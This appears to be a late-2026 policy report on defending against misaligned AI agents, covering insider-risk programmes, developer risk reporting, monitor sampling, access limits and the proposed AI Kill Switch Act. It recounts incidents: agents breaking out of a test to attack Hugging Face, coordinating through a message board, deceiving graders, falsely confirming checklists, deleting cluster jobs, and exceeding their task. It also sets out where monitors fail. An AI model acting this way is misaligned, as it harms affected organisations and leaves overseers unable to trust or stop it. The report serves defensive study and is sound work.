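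Most ordinary companies fit the $5.05m column, where specialised preparation never pays for itself. They should spend nearly all of their misalignment budget on the list, the permissions and the logs, and set aside a few days a year to check whether their position has changed. It changes when they give an agent wider access or the developer replaces the model behind it, and either can happen without the security team knowing.

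Some companies don't realise that their AI agents could cause losses far beyond the company itself. A coding agent could do so if it can release software updates that install themselves on thousands of customers' machines, and so could an agent that can move large sums of money. It makes more sense to sort agents by what they can access than to apply one policy to the whole company.

### Governments and other high-stakes users

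Government agencies have long dealt with trusted people who do harm from inside. The usual American definition of insider risk requires authorised access and harm to national security, "wittingly or unwittingly", so the insider need not intend harm. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argues that AI models now fit this definition.

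AI models run on classified US military networks. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users, and agents that staff build on it may work with some of the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Pistillo and colleagues list harmful behaviour that researchers have seen in tests, including leaking information, sabotage and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere. They also include mistakes, such as accidentally disclosing classified material. Because both can cause harm, a security team can treat an agent as an insider risk without first deciding whether it is misaligned.

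Existing insider-threat programmes mostly don't cover AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues found that most of the policies they reviewed define an insider as "a person" or "personnel". An agency could therefore have a thorough process for reviewing an analyst who starts downloading unusual files, but none for an agent that does the same under the analyst's instructions. Pistillo and colleagues think this gap may even make models a greater risk than people, since programmes for people are already running.

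They recommend that, at a minimum, an agency test each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously once it is there, and add controls that prevent harm even if the model gets past the tests and monitoring. They also want agencies to decide in advance which behaviour should lead to a model losing access and who carries out the review, and to keep checking a model's reliability after purchase. These continued checks are more important for models than for people, because a single update can replace the model behind every account on the same day.

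Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the two kinds of risk "functionally indistinguishable". Much of their evidence of misaligned behaviour comes from artificial tests, and they concede that models may not behave the same way in use. Some methods for managing staff have no obvious equivalent for models, which have no careers to lose. But an agency can replay a situation to a model a thousand times, which it can't do with an employee. The comparison is more useful for deciding who is responsible for watching agents than for deciding how to watch them.

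Terry Childs, the principal engineer of San Francisco's fibre-optic network, had legitimate administrative access to it and denied the city control over parts of it. This human case suggests that an agency should start by avoiding giving any agent the only working control over a system, which is much easier to arrange before a mission depends on the agent.

High-stakes users should also pay for specialised preparation now. An ordinary company has reason to wait because it can undo harm more easily and prepare in less time. For a high-stakes user, the harm may be impossible to undo, as when a leak exposes an informant. An agency that has to train investigators and change its rules may also need years, so it can't wait for clear evidence that models can evade oversight. It should still limit access first, since that takes less time and also helps against attackers already targeting government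 systems.

*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three American agencies published ten voluntary practices in October that agencies can use, from preparing for an incident to reporting one. Because the practices are voluntary, they don't close the gap in insider-risk programmes, where somebody still has to make a particular office responsible for AI agents.

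### AI developers

A developer's future losses are the largest and the hardest for anyone else to prevent, so most specialised preparation should address them. Outsiders also have the least information about these risks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release. OpenAI used GPT-4 this way for about six months, and Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. During this internal use, the models may have access to training systems and safety tests, with little outside scrutiny.

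Delaney and colleagues propose regular reports on this internal use. The reports would cover misbehaving models and malicious employees, and would ask of each whether they have the means, the motive and the opportunity to do serious harm, much as METR did in the spring. A developer would decide when to report by asking three questions:

- Is the system riskier than any the company has released? It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or come from a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If not, the developer needs no new report.
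- Has something undermined the last argument that internal use is safe? If so, the developer should update the argument within 14 days.
- Have three months passed since the last report? If so, it should send another, even if little has changed, because many small changes can add up.

Delaney and colleagues also argue that safety arguments based on a model's lack of capability to do harm are the most likely to weaken as models improve. Arguments based on lack of opportunity are strongest when people regularly try to break the controls. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about motive to matter most in the long run, although motive is difficult to measure. A developer whose case rests mainly on limited capability, as METR thought Anthropic's did, should already be gathering the evidence that will have to replace it.

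Developers would have to include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions in the reports. They would also have to explain why they don't expect serious misalignment found at another company to occur at their own. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, every developer that rewards persistence in training would have had to explain why its own agents wouldn't do the same.

Where a developer uses AI to monitor AI, Delaney and colleagues want to know what share of known bad behaviour the monitor flags and how often it raises false alarms. The share of traffic the monitor checks matters just as much. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the share of internal traffic that Anthropic's monitors sampled, which ranged from all of it in one category to 0.2% or less in others. The hacking incidents that helped raise the risk rating were in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

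Sampling more requests could make a monitor much more likely to catch a misbehaving agent. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests while misbehaving, and the monitor samples each one independently and recognises the problem in any it samples. The monitor has about an 18% chance of noticing if it samples 0.2% of requests, and about an 87% chance if it samples 2%. Real monitors miss some problems in the requests they sample, so the true chances would be lower, but few measures against future models offer such a large gain at a cost that a developer can work out in advance.

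Raising the sampling rate doesn't help with activity that nobody records. In one of Anthropic's cases, an agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster while working for an employee whose use was not logged. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

These reports have some legal backing. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to report on it every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, so a company can comply with a weak plan. The EU's code of practice is more detailed but applies only to companies that sign it.

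Delaney and colleagues seem too lenient in proposing to accept internal use if it adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available systems. As public models become more dangerous, this baseline rises, so a developer could pass the test while its own models get steadily riskier. The comparison works better for misuse, since a criminal could use a public model instead, than for sabotage of the developer's next model, since no public model has the necessary access. Delaney and colleagues do count extra access as extra risk, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

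They also acknowledge that reporting can't replace technical safeguards and is useful only to the extent that the regulator can assess it. OpenAI's unheeded alert in June shows that better information isn't enough by itself. Before developers spend more on producing alerts, they should make sure somebody has the duty and the authority to stop a run.

### Does relying on developers leave everyone else exposed?

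An ordinary company that spends almost nothing on future models is trusting developers to deal with them. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that companies can't necessarily expect AI providers to "police themselves in the way that every organization wants to". Events in 2026 support his view. Other people's agents can also harm a company that uses no agents itself, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

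Developers may also have too little financial incentive to reduce future losses. Suppose 1,000 companies each face the $0.51m expected future loss from the table. A company that spends $1m on its own specialised preparation averts only $0.15m, so none of them should do it. A developer could achieve the same 30% reduction for all of them by spending $50m on a safer model, which would avert about $152m. That spending is worthwhile overall, but a developer that would save only $30m of its own losses has no financial reason to do it.

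The objection is right that companies can't simply assume developers will act, but that doesn't mean each company should build its own defences against models that may never arrive. In the example, the 1,000 companies could cover the whole cost for $50,000 each and avert losses three times as large. Real companies are unlikely to pool their money this way, but they can get a similar result through contracts that require a developer to disclose incidents and test results, through insurers and trade bodies that set conditions, or by supporting laws that make developers liable for losses to others. Large customers and governments have the most influence here and should use it on behalf of smaller customers.

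Companies also keep some protection if developers fail. Access limits still reduced the future loss by 10% in the example, and they cap what a company's own agents can destroy. Ordinary defences apply to other people's agents, because an escaped agent that breaks in with an exposed password looks much like a criminal doing so. Hugging Face's staff cut off the agents before OpenAI recognised them as its own.

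## Which security measures still work when a model does not cooperate

Cutting off an agent's access needs nothing from the model. Other measures need some cooperation from it, such as obeying a written rule. A team can sort the measures it already has by what they assume:

| Measures | Assumption | Causes of harm covered | Sign that the assumption has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits: narrow permissions, separate credentials, network limits, spending caps, approval for irreversible steps, backups | The agent can't get round the limit or change it | Mistakes, misuse, compromise and misalignment | An agent used an account, machine or web address that nobody had given it |
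| Detection: logs, alerts, trained responders | Somebody notices and acts before the harm is done | All four, if the harm is slow enough and leaves traces | The team learned of an incident from the damage or from an outsider |
| Cooperation: written instructions, self-reports, readable reasoning | The model follows instructions and describes its work truthfully | Mistakes and some misuse; unreliable for compromise and misalignment | The agent's account of its work doesn't match the records |

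### Access limits

Access limits cover all four causes of harm, so nobody has to work out a motive first. But an agent can still do harm within its limits. An agent allowed to pay invoices of up to $1,000 can pay a hundred false ones, so the daily total needs a cap as well as each payment.

If each agent has its own credentials, a team can revoke one agent's access without cutting off anyone else, and can see in the log which agent acted. Darktrace, a security company, reports that the NCSC recommends giving agents their own identities. According to OpenAI's technical report, many research jobs at the company shared one credential for the internal service that agents turned into a message board.

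If an agent writes its own description of an irreversible step that needs approval, the approval depends on the agent's honesty. The approver should therefore see the actual command or payment, taken directly from the system that will carry it out. Backups let a team undo deletions if the agent's account can't delete the backups too, but they don't help with data that has already left the organization.

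Access limits fail when people loosen them or an agent finds a flaw. OpenAI recommends several overlapping controls that don't depend on one another, since no single control is fully robust. If two controls each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, only 1% of attempts get past both, but if both rely on the same software, as many as 10% may. Even at 1%, a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and OpenAI's agents posted what they found for the others to use.

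### Detection

In July, three organisations noticed misbehaving agents through fairly ordinary monitoring. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and that a combination of signals revealed the break-in. The company could then reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The alerts at AISI and OpenAI also came from general security monitoring. None of these alerts came from reading an agent's reasoning, so this kind of detection can work on a model that lies, as long as the model can't alter the records.

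Detection is weakest against harm that looks like normal work. If an authorised employee asks an agent for a file that both are allowed to open, nothing in the log looks odd, even if the employee plans to sell it. The same goes for a misaligned agent that deliberately does safety research badly.

Monitoring also has to be fast enough for the team to prevent harm. On 10 July, OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials. About 19 hours later they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and more than 11 hours after that they ran their own commands there. A team that reacted within an hour of the agents finding the credentials could have prevented the break-in. But an agent can delete a database in seconds, and an alert is then mainly useful for letting the team know it has to restore the backup.

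### Measures that need cooperation

Written instructions are easy to add and often work very well, as they did in OpenAI's tests of its standard customer set-up. They are a good defence against mistakes, because a confused model will usually follow a clearer rule, but a poor one against compromise, because the attacker is also giving the model instructions.

A model can also accept permission from the wrong source. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on as if somebody had authorised the attack.

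Self-reports have the same weakness, as Greenblatt found when his agents falsely confirmed that they had gone through a checklist. A team can use self-reports to find things in a long piece of work, but it should check the important claims against something the agent didn't write.

Readable reasoning is more useful, because models have so far written down a lot that they had reason to hide. OpenAI's agents wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the grader. The company says that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but they were not running on these tests. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident and the next one may look different. The method also depends on models continuing to write down their plans. If models mention cheating less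 often in their reasoning but cheat no less often in the finished work, as in Google's training accident, reading the reasoning is no longer a reliable way to detect cheating.

Teams should keep using these measures because they help with most of what goes wrong with agents today. But teams should not rely on them alone to prevent irreversible harm.

### How much of OpenAI's repair was ordinary security

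OpenAI's technical report ends with a plan of action that lists 34 numbered changes. Fourteen concern the security of the company's research systems and four concern incident response, so more than half the list would look familiar to a bank's security team. Another 13 concern training and testing the models, and three concern reading their reasoning and acting on what it reveals. These counts don't measure the cost or importance of the changes.

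Before the incident, the agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could use a shared service that had one. OpenAI is now restricting outbound traffic to a short list of approved destinations and adding controls meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. Risky code has to run inside isolated virtual machines. Two separate layers restrict the network, so that a flaw in one doesn't let unapproved traffic through. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm when accessed.

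These measures would also make sense against human intruders, but the pace at which OpenAI expects intruders to find gaps is less ordinary. The company warns that small, unrelated changes can open a gap over days or weeks, and it plans to have its own models test the defences continuously. Using models makes sense for speed, but it brings back some reliance on their cooperation, because a misaligned model could leave out a flaw it had found. People should check that the models report flaws that are already known.

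The plan also tries to change what the agents want to do. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI is therefore training models to say when a task is broken, ask for clarification or stop, and rewarding them when they do. It is also training them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. If the training works, fewer agents will test the limits. Doing both is sensible because the isolation should still hold if the training fails.

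### When no barrier is broken

Better isolation would have helped the UK AI Security Institute less, because it had given its agents internet access on purpose. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls the OpenAI case a containment failure because the agents defeated security controls. Bhushan calls the British case an authority failure because the agents used access they already had to go far beyond their task. Anthropic's incidents don't fit neatly into either category. Its models broke no barrier to reach the internet, but only because somebody had left open a connection that was meant to be closed.

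Ordinary companies are more likely to have authority failures because they give agents real accounts to do real work. Bhushan, who designs authorisation systems for companies, argues that an agent's identity alone isn't enough to decide what it may do at a given moment. A system should also check who delegated the task and whether the action belongs to it. Authority should shrink each time one agent or program hands work to another. If the sales-report agent starts a second agent to draw a chart, the second should get the figures for that chart and access that expires within minutes, rather than the first agent's database account. Bhushan would also keep long-lasting passwords away from the model and have a separate gateway supply short-lived ones after each check.

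This is good advice for systems a company controls, but it would have helped little in the British case. The agents acted through public accounts on other people's websites, for which the institute had issued no credentials. A list of permitted websites would have helped more, though it would also have made the test less realistic. An ordinary company rarely needs that realism and can usually work within such a list.

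### Containment without detection

Developers quickly tightened their containment in response to the summer's incidents. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with AI's capabilities, and that people can't contain or control what they can't see.

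The British case supports this, since the agents went unnoticed for about three days. The second half of the argument is slightly too strong, because some limits work even when nobody is watching. For example, an agent without a password for the payment system can't make payments. But Verma is right that containment alone isn't control, because a team that never checks can't tell whether somebody has since given the agent that password.

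Detection alone isn't control either, as OpenAI's decision to let its tests continue after the June alert showed.

### Who can stop a model

Since June, OpenAI has changed its default response to a serious alert from continuing the activity to stopping it. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something serious, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also setting out who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, and it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically.

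Other teams can copy this rule without the technology. A company needs to name someone who can revoke an agent's credentials at night and won't be punished for a false alarm. It should also plan how the work will continue without the agent, since people will hesitate to stop one that runs the payroll.

An operator can stop only its own agents. The developer can stop serving a model to everyone, but if it has published the model for download, whoever runs a copy has to stop that copy. Some companies now ask for kill-switch terms in their contracts with AI vendors, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*.

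A developer can miss a copy of a model even when it is willing to shut the model down. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work using the family of models behind the attack, but they found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. The company hadn't found every place where one of the models was running, though the models weren't resisting. This is another reason to keep an up-to-date list of agents.

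### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security require large developers to keep the ability to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down. Developers would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The department could then order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. A company could appeal, but it would have to obey in the meantime or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day.

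The bill is not law and was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. He will join the House Democratic leadership in January.

The bill would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and only companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A lawyer quoted by TechTarget says this should reassure companies that merely use AI. But those companies could still lose a model they depend on if the department ordered its developer to shut it down. Under the bill, the department would therefore consider the risk to critical infrastructure and gentler steps, such as slowing a model down or moving work to an earlier version.

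The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack that prompted it, because the attack began in a test and the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the exclusion still applied. Congress should settle this in the bill's text, because all the major incidents of the summer began in tests.

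The government could also learn of an attack too late to stop it. The agents' main attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, and a company could lawfully report such an incident 12 days after it ended. The government's power would be more useful against a developer that refused to act on a continuing problem than against a fast attack.

Semafor raises the possibility that a clever model might copy itself elsewhere, hide its motives or disable its off switch. Developers should still have a switch and keep it out of the model's reach. Present models mostly can't prevent a shutdown, and a developer that had never built a reliable way to stop them would be less prepared to stop later ones. A switch can't stop a copy running on somebody else's computers, so the developer also has to keep the model from getting out.

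### Events that should change a team's priorities

The Kill Switch Act's definition of an incident is a good start for a team's own list because it includes observable conduct, such as interfering with a shutdown or hiding an action from a monitor. It also counts unintended harm that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million, but a team that waited for harm on that scale would act far too late. The FRONTIER Act (2026), another House bill, adds unauthorised access to a model's weights, the files needed to run a copy.

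A team should rule out a mistake or an attacker before it reads much into a single case. It should also ask whether an event at another organisation involved a model that it uses itself. With those checks done, any of these events is a reason to move effort towards models that can evade oversight:

- An agent conceals its actions from human reviewers or tampers with their records. OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic grader, so this would be a real change.
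- An agent doing real work carries on after confirming that a stop order is genuine, or interferes with the means of stopping it.
- Monitors catch a clearly smaller share of staged misbehaviour after an upgrade to a new model.
- An agent's written reasoning no longer accounts for what it did, or evaluators find that the model can plan long tasks without writing anything down.
- An incident comes to light only through its damage, although monitoring was running and covered that agent.
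- The developer or an outside evaluator says that it can no longer rely on the model being too weak to do serious harm.
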